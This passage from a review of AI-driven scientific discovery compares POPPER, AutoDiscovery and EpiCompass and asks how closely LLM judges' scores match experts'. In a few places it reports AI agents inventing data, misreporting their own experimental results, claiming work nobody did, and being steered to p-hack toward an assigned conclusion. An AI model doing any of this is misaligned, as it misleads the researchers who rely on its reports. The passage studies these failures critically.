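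The measured error rates would not reveal much of this problem. Shuffling a column destroys confounding along with any real effect, so the false hypotheses in the experiment were easier to reject than false hypotheses in real data would be. The theorem also assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data. Many of the biological tables are public, and a model trained on papers about them might pick a test because those papers reported its result. Published results would not help it pick tests on shuffled data, so the error rates would not reflect this problem either.

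Huang and colleagues collected 128 failed runs and had o1 sort them by cause, then checked 30 of its labels by hand and agreed with 93 percent. The most common causes were:

- misinterpreted p-values (35.9 percent)
- tests too weak to settle the question (28.1 percent)
- tests that did not follow from the main hypothesis (17.2 percent)
- faulty implementation (8.6 percent)

Only one run involved invented data or results. In one false positive, the design agent sensibly proposed checking whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The resulting p-value was highly significant but did not answer the design agent's question.

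Later work suggests that p-values from agents need checking even when the question is right. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine, each with a reference analysis reviewed by experts. On the harder half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the correct conclusion 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Its conclusion was correct and its p-value close to the reference only 30.5 percent of the time. On the easier tasks, the figures were 92.9 and 64.7 percent. Some of the mismatched p-values may come from defensible alternative methods, but others were mistakes. In a cancer dataset, the model noticed a few extreme values but still ran a linear regression, and it reported an association that was created by those values and disappeared in a rank-based test.

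Miao and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model on simulated problems with known answers. It reached the correct conclusion on 65.8 percent of the harder tasks, so training helps, but not yet enough for us to trust an agent's p-value without checking it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns of a danger besides poor choice of method. An LLM may accidentally train a predictive model on the data meant for testing it, which makes p-values so artificially low that no later correction can help.

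An agent can also vary the analysis to get a p-value that favors a chosen conclusion. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, such as whom to include and what to adjust for. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855. POPPER's formula converts 0.0006 to an e-value of 20.4, which is enough to pass at α = 0.05 with a single test.

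The two results conflict less than they seem to, since the second agent's margin of error includes the first agent's estimate. The example still shows why a valid p-value requires someone to choose the analysis before seeing the result. POPPER's design agent does not see the data, which helps, but the execution agent both sees the data and chooses the statistical test. Huang and colleagues found no signs of deliberate p-hacking in the failed runs.

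This approach cannot test a hypothesis if no existing data contain the result, as with blocking protein X. Under POPPER's instructions, the agent that writes the final summary must call a hypothesis false whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if the agent believes the original hypothesis is true. A promising idea without suitable data can therefore get the same verdict as a false one. This matters in exploratory research, where the newest ideas tend to have the least data.

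Finally, α limits the false positive rate but does not guarantee any minimum positive predictive value (the share of passing hypotheses that are true). Huang and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis submitted to POPPER were false, every pass would be a mistake.

### Searching for surprises

Unlike POPPER, which needs someone to supply a hypothesis, AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AUTODISCOVERY*, 2025) starts with only a dataset. It proposes its own hypotheses, tests them with code, and chooses what to explore next based on how surprising the results are to the system.

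AutoDiscovery measures Bayesian surprise, or how far evidence moves a belief. It asks a language model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks another 30 times after showing it the test results. Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true." The system adds one imaginary answer of each kind, a standard way to represent starting without an opinion, so the initial belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If only three of the second 30 answers are "true," pooling all the answers gives an updated belief of 28/62, or 0.45. The finding counts as a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and explores more on branches that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones.

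Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses per run, this search found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods. People with a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical subject also found 67 percent of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising. When the model's direct ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness guided the search instead, the figure was 11 to 21 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call these raters domain experts, but recruited them online, and the raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

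Two authors examined 175 experiments to check whether the tests were sound. They judged 98.6 percent valid, meaning that the available data allowed the experiment and that it helped to settle the hypothesis. In 98.0 percent, they judged that the code faithfully carried out the plan. However, all 175 experiments came from a single run on one dataset about body weight, and the raters were checking their own system. They also did not repeat the analyses with other methods or data. GPT-5.4's regression on the cancer dataset might well have passed the same check, because the code did what the plan required and the plan addressed the hypothesis.

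Rewarding surprise is also risky. False results are often surprising because they are false, so a search through 500 analyses of one dataset will tend to favor flukes, and the surprise score has no equivalent of POPPER's α. The score may also exaggerate novelty. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that the original system kept comparing results with the model's initial beliefs, even when the system's earlier findings already implied those results. Updating the beliefs as evidence came in cut the number of surprises by 37 percent.

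The model's beliefs are also unreliable because it can fail to weigh new evidence against its earlier view. In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues describe asking GPT-4o about the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, which it initially believed at 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its belief was 0.51, as if it had never had an opinion. Combining the two sets of answers by formula gave 0.74, which is why AutoDiscovery does that calculation outside the model.

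### When the agent can run new experiments

Fa and Culjak's main objection to POPPER is that its "experiments" are analyses of existing data. More analysis of the same data can multiply plausible explanations, while a new experiment can rule some out. They still recommend using agents to attack claims in this way, but argue that the output should count as a hypothesis, not a conclusion, until an experiment confirms it. This is a mild restriction for a group that only wants to decide what to test next, since a pass is then a reason to do the experiment.

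Huang and colleagues designed POPPER so that it could also use laboratory experiments or simulations. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to simulated worlds where an agent chooses its own experiments to find a hidden law. In one benchmark, the agent sets the masses and distance of two bodies and observes the force between them under an altered law of gravity. The adapted POPPER tries to refute the agent's answer before the agent submits it.

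Adding a final round of attempted refutation with POPPER did not reliably improve a basic agent, at least in this adapted form. On a benchmark about enzyme reactions, it raised accuracy from 64.2 to 75.3 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but lowered it from 87.7 to 70.4 percent with Gemini-3.7-Flash. On the benchmark of altered physical laws, it added about seven points with each of those models and nothing with a third.

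Yu and colleagues' own system, EpiCompass, did better in all of these comparisons. It records whether each experiment supports or conflicts with each hypothesis, and it rechecks the whole record whenever a new result or hypothesis is added. In the physics tasks, the share of runs in which the agent kept a hypothesis despite recognizing contrary evidence fell from 15.7 percent with the basic agent to 9.5 percent. The share with hallucinated claims fell from 25.1 to 19.8 percent, so even with EpiCompass the agent misreported data from its own experiments in about one run in five. EpiCompass also lacks POPPER's statistical guarantee, because a language model sets the level of confidence in each hypothesis.

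In these simulations, an experiment takes moments and the correct law is known. Physical tests are much harder to build into a closed loop, in which results feed into the next round of research without a person. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, nine of which ran a closed loop. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates LLM agents.

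## How closely do automated scores match experts' scores?

A validation agent that can neither run a test nor find suitable data has to rely on opinion, and researchers usually check that opinion by comparing it with experts' opinions. The results of these comparisons vary widely. In the largest study, LLM judges' scores agreed little with those of working scientists. In several smaller studies from 2026, a judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

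### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports the largest comparison, which is based on a survey. A language model extracted the puzzle and background facts from each of 121,640 preprints, most of them in biology and medicine, and 26 models proposed hypotheses from that material alone. The survey team then contacted the preprints' authors. Each scientist rated five hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After dropping careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

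Three LLM judges then used the same rubric and 1-to-9 scale. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. The o4-mini scores came closest to the scientists' scores, but no judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion.

A standard formula makes that number easier to picture. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve and r is their correlation, the share of pairs that the judge and the expert put in the same order is:

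1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.35, this gives 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team's direct test gave similar figures. When judges were asked to pick the better of two hypotheses rated by the same scientist, they chose the one the scientist had rated higher in 53 to 61 percent of pairs. Some choices changed when the team reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

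Scoring each hypothesis separately and then comparing the scores worked worse. With this method, the searching judge matched 55 percent of the scientists' preferences on probability, 43 percent on novelty and 41 percent on feasibility. Judges often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score, and a tie cannot match a preference, so results below 50 percent do not necessarily mean that the judge favored the hypothesis the scientists liked less. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how rare a hypothesis's word sequences are, also performed near chance.

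The scientists rated hypotheses about their own papers, so they may have known things that an automated judge could not, such as a failed pilot experiment that the prompt did not mention. They also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings in ways that a judge could not predict.

### Judges that rarely reject

The automated judges were mainly too lenient. The scientists gave weak hypotheses harsh scores, while the judges scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

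Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found similar leniency in a different setting. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings into a single score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed. Seven models, the newest of them OpenAI's GPT-5, then scored 277 ideas set aside for testing, using a summary of each idea and abstracts of related work. The reviewers' ratings put 15 of these ideas in the "not novel" category, and no model correctly identified any of them.

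The other scores were not much better. Schopf and Färber calculated F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, for each of the five possible scores and averaged the results. GPT-5 had the highest average, 17.2 out of 100, but picking scores at random would be expected to get about 18.5. The models' scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, while answering "3" every time would have given an average difference of only 0.86.

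Yet the models' reasons resembled the reviewers'. By another model's count, GPT-5 mentioned about 90 percent of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out in an idea, and 86 percent of the new ones. It could apparently tell known elements from new ones, but not how heavily reviewers would weigh each, so a sensible explanation is little reason to trust the score that comes with it. Part of the gap in scores may come from the inputs, because the reviewers had read whole papers, including the experiments, and the models had read summaries.

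### Do judges prefer AI-written hypotheses?

The survey team also had two AI judges rate the scientists' own hypotheses for novelty. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. Both judges seem to favor AI-written hypotheses, but the survey cannot show that they were wrong, because the scientists rated only the AI-written ones.

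Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared experts' and LLMs' judgments of research questions, which come a step before hypotheses. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer science papers, and GPT-5.5 wrote five alternatives for each paper from the earlier work it had built on. In 50 cases, two experts judged whether the paper's question or the best of the five alternatives was less obvious, without knowing which was which. One expert preferred the paper's question in 78 percent of cases and the other in 56 percent. The LLM judges leaned towards GPT-5.5's questions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred in 82 percent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52 percent.

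An expert and a judge agreed as little as 22 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 60 percent of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, so guessing would not produce 50 percent agreement. The last column of this table shows how often two raters would agree by chance, given how often each chose each answer.

| Raters | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
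| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |

The agreement figures are low almost entirely because experts and judges leaned in opposite directions. Apart from those leanings, a judge's choice in a particular case did very little to predict an expert's choice. Even the two experts agreed with each other only 11 points above chance.

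The judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions may be partly an artifact of how wins were counted. Each judge scored the paper's question alongside all five of GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.5 won if any of the five scored higher. If a judge ranked the six questions at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. Gemini's 82 percent is therefore weak evidence that it prefers AI-written questions. A preference for its own prose can't explain its choices either, because Gemini had also worded the reconstructed version of each paper's question.

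The experts' preference is harder to dismiss. They found many of the generated questions narrow, more like small tweaks to a background paper than new directions. Gemini's ratings agreed with them when Sinhahajari and colleagues had it rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow). The papers' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even though GPT-5.5's average included only the broadest question from each set of five. Gemini could detect the narrowness, but apparently did not lower its non-obviousness ratings because of it.

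### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Noise in the experts' ratings may explain some of the weak agreement, but the survey team's own reward model suggests that it does not explain all of it. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' preferences and tested it on pairs of hypotheses left out of the training data. The biology version picked the hypothesis that the scientist preferred in 69 percent of pairs for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. The social science version scored 64, 67 and 62 percent. The strongest general-purpose reward model scored between 49 and 55 percent. The scientists' ratings therefore contain patterns that a model can learn, and judges that had not been trained on them missed those patterns.

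A laboratory would still have to choose which qualities to train a model on. A model trained only on novelty scored 41 to 49 percent at predicting feasibility, no better than guessing.

The team says its models beat the 61 percent agreement it found between peer reviewers, but this comparison is rough. The 61 percent comes from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, where reviewers judged whole papers instead of short hypotheses. The team ranked pairs of papers by the scores in one reviewer slot, such as "Reviewer 1," and checked whether another slot gave the same order. Different people fill the same slot for different papers, so a strict reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the other could reverse the order. The reward model had an easier target, because one scientist judged both hypotheses in each pair it predicted. We would need to know how often a second biologist agrees with the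 first on the same hypotheses before we could call 69 percent close to the highest score achievable.

### Judges that keep pace with experts

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., December 2026) reports the best result for an untrained judge of research ideas. The paper describes a system that proposes ideas for AI research and a test of LLM judges against three human experts. The test used 72 ideas, twelve from each of six idea-generating systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra, and the experts did not know which system had produced which idea. Averaged over six criteria, including novelty, importance and soundness, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Astra, acting as a judge, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores. By the formula above, either correlation means putting about 70 percent of pairs of ideas in the same order.

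Astra had also written the ideas it was judging. This probably did little to inflate the correlation, because a general bias toward its own work would raise all 72 scores together, and such a shift does not affect a correlation. For the same reason, the result does not rule out that Astra scored too leniently.

A shared preference for detail could have inflated the agreement between Astra and the experts. When Liu and colleagues expanded short idea summaries into full research plans without changing the core idea, the judges' average soundness score for one of their systems rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. The six systems wrote in different formats, and the team did not standardize them before the experts saw the ideas. If the experts also reward detail, some of their agreement with Astra would reflect how the ideas were written up.

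Comparing 0.59 with 0.57 is also fair only if Astra's figure measures its agreement with individual experts. The average of three experts' scores is less noisy than any one expert's scores, so it is easier to match. If 0.59 is the correlation with that average, Astra's correlation with a single expert would be about 0.50, below the experts' 0.57.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found that a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. The experts were 50 people recruited online, all with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. They compared research reports that an AI pipeline had written after developing an idea and running experiments on it, so they were not judging hypotheses alone. The study used only ten pairs of reports, with five experts rating each pair.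 The 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54 to 80 percent, which includes the experts' rate of 58 percent.

A judge can also agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other just by picking the answer most of them prefer. Suppose four of five experts prefer report A. A judge that picks A agrees with 80 percent of them, but two experts drawn at random agree with each other only 60 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 picked the majority's choice in eight of the ten pairs of reports.

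The same paper's comparison for bare ideas is less encouraging. Of three sources of ideas, Gemini ranked last with human raters but first with an automated judge, GPT-5.5. Ten paid raters gave Claude's ideas an average quality score of 4.03, random combinations of concepts 3.75, and Gemini's ideas 3.68. In a tournament judged by GPT-5.5, Gemini's ideas won 54 percent of their matches, Claude's 49 percent and the random combinations 41 percent. This is only weak evidence of disagreement, because GPT-5.5 was looking for original but coherent ideas rather than overall quality, and the people rated only ten ideas per method.

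The highest correlations come from Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*. Their system explores a dataset and produces claims about it, and their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each claim from 1 to 5. Two annotators with PhD-level training scored 120 claims on each of two criteria:

- **Discovery value**, or how much a claim adds to a basic first analysis of the data. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.78, and the annotators' correlation with each other was 0.86.
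- **Evidential support**, or how well the analysis backs the claim. The figures were 0.69 and 0.81.

The judge did well but fell short of the annotators on both criteria, even though it had the advantage of being compared with their average. The claims also came with analysis results, so rating their support is more like checking finished work than predicting whether a new hypothesis is right.

Finished work was also the subject of a study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. AI agents did the research and wrote it up, and GPT-6 Astra graded the results against checklists based on those conditions. For the comparison, the scientists read anonymized papers by three of the agents and wrote down their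 criticisms. Where a checklist covered the point a scientist had raised, Lee and colleagues recorded whether Astra had reached the same verdict:

| What the scientist commented on | Number of comments | Astra's verdict matched |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the goal of the follow-up | 41 | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 69% |

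In one disagreement, the checklists missed whether a paper's discussion of earlier work supported its argument. A scientist complained that the paper summarized this work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Astra had confidently given the paper credit on this point because the comparisons with earlier methods were there.

These percentages mostly measure how often Astra caught a fault that the scientist had raised. They leave out faults that Astra found and the scientist would have dismissed, so an overly harsh grader would score well. Astra failed 114 of the 135 AI-written papers on integrity, often because a paper claimed work that nobody had done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. An LLM judge can evidently reject a paper when asked whether a specific condition holds.

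### Why the results differ

The main comparisons differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | What people judged | Judge with expert | Expert with expert | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of scientists* | Hypotheses about their own papers | Correlation of at most 0.35 | Not measured on these hypotheses | 25,139 sets of ratings |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Non-obviousness of research questions | 22–40% agreement | 60% | 50 comparisons |
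| Liu and colleagues | Ideas for AI research | Correlation of 0.43–0.59 | 0.57 | 72 ideas |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on completed AI research | 68% agreement | 58% | 10 pairs |
| Chen and colleagues, *Stateful Discovery* | Claims from data analysis | Correlation of 0.69 and 0.78 | 0.81 and 0.86 | 120 claims per criterion |
| Lee and colleagues | Completed follow-up papers | 69–100% of comments matched | Not measured | 247 comments |

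We can isolate the effect of some of these differences, because a single study changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

**The strength of the judge** affects agreement with the experts. On the same 72 ideas, agreement ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of five judges, to 0.59 for Astra. The judges in the survey of scientists date from 2025, so a current model would probably do better than 0.35, but finding out how much better would require running it on the same hypotheses.

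The strength of the judge model does not fully explain how closely its scores match experts' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores followed the annotators' closely in *Stateful Discovery*, but the same model was one of the judges that barely beat chance on the non-obviousness of research questions. The difference must therefore come from the task, the material or the raters.

**The criterion** matters too. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the judge, the scientists and the papers stayed the same, but the match fell from 100 percent for meeting a stated goal to 69 percent for scientific quality. Similarly, when judging the research questions, Gemini agreed with the experts on narrowness but not on non-obviousness. Judges seem to agree with experts most when the criterion spells out what to look for, and asking whether a hypothesis is promising gives little such guidance.

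**The scoring format** changes the result even when the judges and the material stay the same. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had their two judges score questions one at a time, both judges rated one of GPT-5.5's questions less obvious than the paper's own in 27 percent of cases. When the judges scored all the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49 percent. Side-by-side comparison forces a judge to break ties, which helps if the judge breaks them the way an expert would. It helped in the survey of scientists, but here it moved the judges further from the experts.

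Absolute scores also vary between judges. Astra gave the ideas from one InsightPro workflow an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 3.26. A cutoff of 4 could therefore pass very different numbers of ideas depending on the judge.

Repeating the same request can also change a model's grade, which limits how consistently the model can match experts. Lee and colleagues had Astra grade 52 papers four times each, and it gave the same overall grade all four times for 87 percent of them. Opus 5.5 did so for 58 percent.

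The survey of scientists used authors as raters, while most of the other studies used outside experts. Authors know more about the puzzle but also have a stake in it, and either could lower their agreement with a judge. No study had authors and outsiders rate the same hypotheses, so we cannot tell how much of the survey's low correlation comes from its raters and how much from its older judges.

The range of quality in the sample can affect agreement as much as the judge does. Raters agree on a ranking more easily when some hypotheses are excellent and others worthless than when all are decent. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with an expert's on a typical set of hypotheses, choosing a sample in which the judge's scores are spread 1.5 times as widely raises the correlation to about 0.65, though neither rater has improved. Chen, Liu and Yang sampled claims from across the judge's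 range of scores, and some of the five systems in their study mostly produced simple descriptive claims. The scientists in the survey compared five hypotheses about a single puzzle, which probably differed less in quality. A group with 300 fibrosis targets from one generator probably has a similarly narrow range to judge.

Some papers compare average scores instead of individual ones, which is a much weaker test because two raters can have the same average and still rank the same items in opposite orders. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, had AI agents write research proposals. The o1-mini judge's overall quality scores averaged 7.52 out of 10, and the human reviewers' averaged 7.40. These averages also covered different sets of proposals, since the judge scored 1,000 and the reviewers scored only the top five on each of 20 topics.

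The favorable studies are also too small to show that an automated judge equals an expert. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on a single criterion has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.7, so the judge could be clearly worse than an expert or clearly better. The survey of scientists is large enough to establish its finding that the judges of 2025 agreed only weakly with authors.

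None of these studies measured how well a model like Astra matches a liver biologist's ranking of 300 untested drug targets, which is the most relevant comparison for the fibrosis group. The studies with the newest judges tested them on AI research, on mostly computational physics and chemistry, or on claims that came with an analysis. The one large study of untested hypotheses in biology and medicine used judges that are now more than a year old.

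## How good a standard is expert judgement?

Every comparison between an LLM judge and a panel of experts uses the experts' scores as the standard. But experts disagree with each other, so "matching the experts" could mean predicting one expert's scores or predicting the opinion the experts share. How well an LLM judge can do depends on how much the experts agree.

### A panel with no measurable agreement

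Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six language models to plan an analysis of public data that would find a set of genes to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts then rated the overall quality of 21 outputs from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had produced each one.

The team measured the experts' agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means both experts gave each output the same score, and an ICC of 0 means two scores for the same output were no closer than scores for two different outputs. The version the team used also falls if one expert is consistently stricter than the other.

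The ICC was −0.15 for a single expert's rating and −0.36 for the average of several experts' ratings, even though averaging usually improves reliability. The true share of variance that the ICC estimates cannot be negative, but the estimate can be when two scores for the same output differ more than chance would predict.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the rating form may have been poor, the experts may have needed more practice with the scale, the plans may have been ambiguous, or the outputs may have been too similar. The scores fit the last explanation well, since the experts differed by only 0.67 points on average. With two experts and 21 outputs, the study is too small to distinguish between these explanations or to show that lung cancer experts generally disagree.

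Experts' ratings correlate weakly but positively in larger samples. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyzed experts' ratings of 98 AI research proposals, half written by people and half by AI. It split each proposal's reviewers into two groups. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility.

Experts seem to agree more on narrow questions, although raw percentages exaggerate the difference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed individual comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a comment was correct and 60 percent of the time on how significant it was. But the study's chance-corrected figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement on correctness, because the scientists considered most comments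 correct, and about 42 percent on significance.

### The same papers, reviewed twice

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 percent. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

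Many of these disagreements were small. The 2021 figure falls to 16 percent if we count decisions the committees had marked as borderline as agreements. But the committees agreed much less about which papers to highlight. One set of committees chose 29 papers for highlighted presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

The fibrosis group wants to choose five targets from 300. If two biologists' scores roughly followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.57, the figure for the experts who judged the InsightPro ideas, their top fives would share only about one target on average.

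Nobody has repeated the experiment at NeurIPS since 2021, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to simulate second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no clear trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9 percent for 2021 with four reviewers per paper, while the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the papers that reached a decision.

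Part of the problem is that reviewers notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, found that only 34 percent of the points in the 2021 reviews also appeared in the other committee's reviews. They also had an LLM check the concrete criticisms against the papers, and it judged 18 percent of them to be clearly refuted. That figure may be too high, because the LLM read the final versions, which the authors could have corrected after the review. In a study with 20 participants, a checklist learned from past reviews cut the error in their ranking of papers, measured against the conference's own ranking, from 0.48 to 0.22.

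### Why expert agreement is not the ceiling

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) argues that an automated method cannot be expected to agree with any one expert more than experts agree with one another. This sounds reasonable but is wrong, because a judge that predicts the majority's choice can do better, as the GPT-5.5 judge that Artiles and colleagues tested did. A simple model shows how much better a judge could do:

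Expert's score = shared opinion + private opinion

The shared opinion is what all the experts would tend to say about a hypothesis, and the private opinion is what is particular to one expert. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a similar model to the 2014 reviews, with an extra term for each reviewer's strictness. After removing the effect of strictness, they found that the shared and private opinions contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

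Suppose the variance of each expert's scores is 100, of which 57 comes from the shared opinion and 43 from the private one. Two experts have only the shared part in common, so their correlation is 57/100, or 0.57. Now take a judge whose scores equal the shared opinion exactly. Its scores have a variance of 57, and its correlation with one expert is:

57 / (√57 × √100) = √0.57 ≈ 0.75

The perfect judge would agree with an expert more closely than a second expert would, because each expert's scores include a private opinion and the judge's do not. Two experts would put about 69 percent of pairs of hypotheses in the same order, while the judge would match an expert on about 77 percent.

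The calculation assumes that the experts' private opinions are unrelated to each other and to the shared opinion, that the experts are equally reliable, and that they all score the same hypotheses. These assumptions can hold quite well. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of language learners' speech, enough for the average to contain almost no noise. Given the single-rater reliability of 0.371, the expected correlation between one rater and the average was about 0.60, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

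The assumptions fail when experts belong to different schools of thought. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that experts rating AI responses disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. A judge that followed one framework could agree with some experts more than the calculated ceiling allows and agree poorly with others, while the average score might be a compromise that none of them holds. A judge trained on one person's ratings could also learn some of the views particular to that person. Its agreement with them would then be limited by how consistently they would repeat their own scores.

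We can apply the same model to GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 with the experts in the InsightPro study. If 0.59 is the correlation with individual experts, Astra's correlation with their shared opinion is 0.59/√0.57, or 0.78, slightly better than a typical expert's 0.75. If it is the correlation with the average of all three experts, the ceiling rises to 0.89 and Astra's correlation with the shared opinion is only 0.66. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by also treating the judge as one more rater and comparing it with each person separately.

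### What experts lean towards

Some of what separates experts' scores is predictable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* examined which AI-written hypotheses its respondents would be willing to pursue, and they preferred those that resembled their own. The survey team measured the similarity between each AI-written hypothesis and the author's own on a scale with a maximum of 1. On the nine-point rating scale, a rise of 0.1 in similarity went with these average changes:

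| Rating | Change |
|---|---|
| Probability of being true | +0.34 |
| Feasibility | +0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.32 |
| Willingness to pursue | +0.13 |

This may not be a bias. The authors had usually gathered evidence for their own hypotheses, so similar hypotheses may be more likely to be true. But a validation agent trained on these ratings would learn to favor ideas close to what the raters already study.

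Scientists also gave probability more weight than novelty. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, perhaps because failed experiments are so expensive in those fields. Favouring probable hypotheses is sensible for a laboratory that can afford five tests and needs one to work, but less so for a laboratory looking for something unexpected.

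Senior scientists, meaning those with more citations, were slightly less willing to pursue the AI-written hypotheses, by a fraction of a point, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Because respondents rated only AI-written hypotheses, the survey cannot show whether senior scientists distrust AI or are committed to their own plans. Developers who train an agent on answers to "would you pursue this?" would build that reluctance into its scores, but could largely avoid this by using ratings of probability instead.

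### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can be wrong even about questions with definite answers, and a hypothesis's merit has no answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved correctly. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. After the corrections, Astra scored 49 out of 50.

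These errors were found because Astra's answers differed from the specialists'. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, its answer would have been marked correct.

A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in older tests. Physicists reviewed six benchmarks. In one, a set of 50 expert-written problems about condensed matter, they repaired 29 questions or solutions and dropped one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then rose from 61 to 87 percent with the same grading method. Some repairs only added an assumption that the question had left out, and did not correct a wrong answer.

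An expert who miscalculates may still judge well which problems are worth solving. Chandra and colleagues think human experts are still needed to set directions because, in their experience, agents that are asked for new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting. They could not quantify this, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Does a noisy standard excuse the judge?

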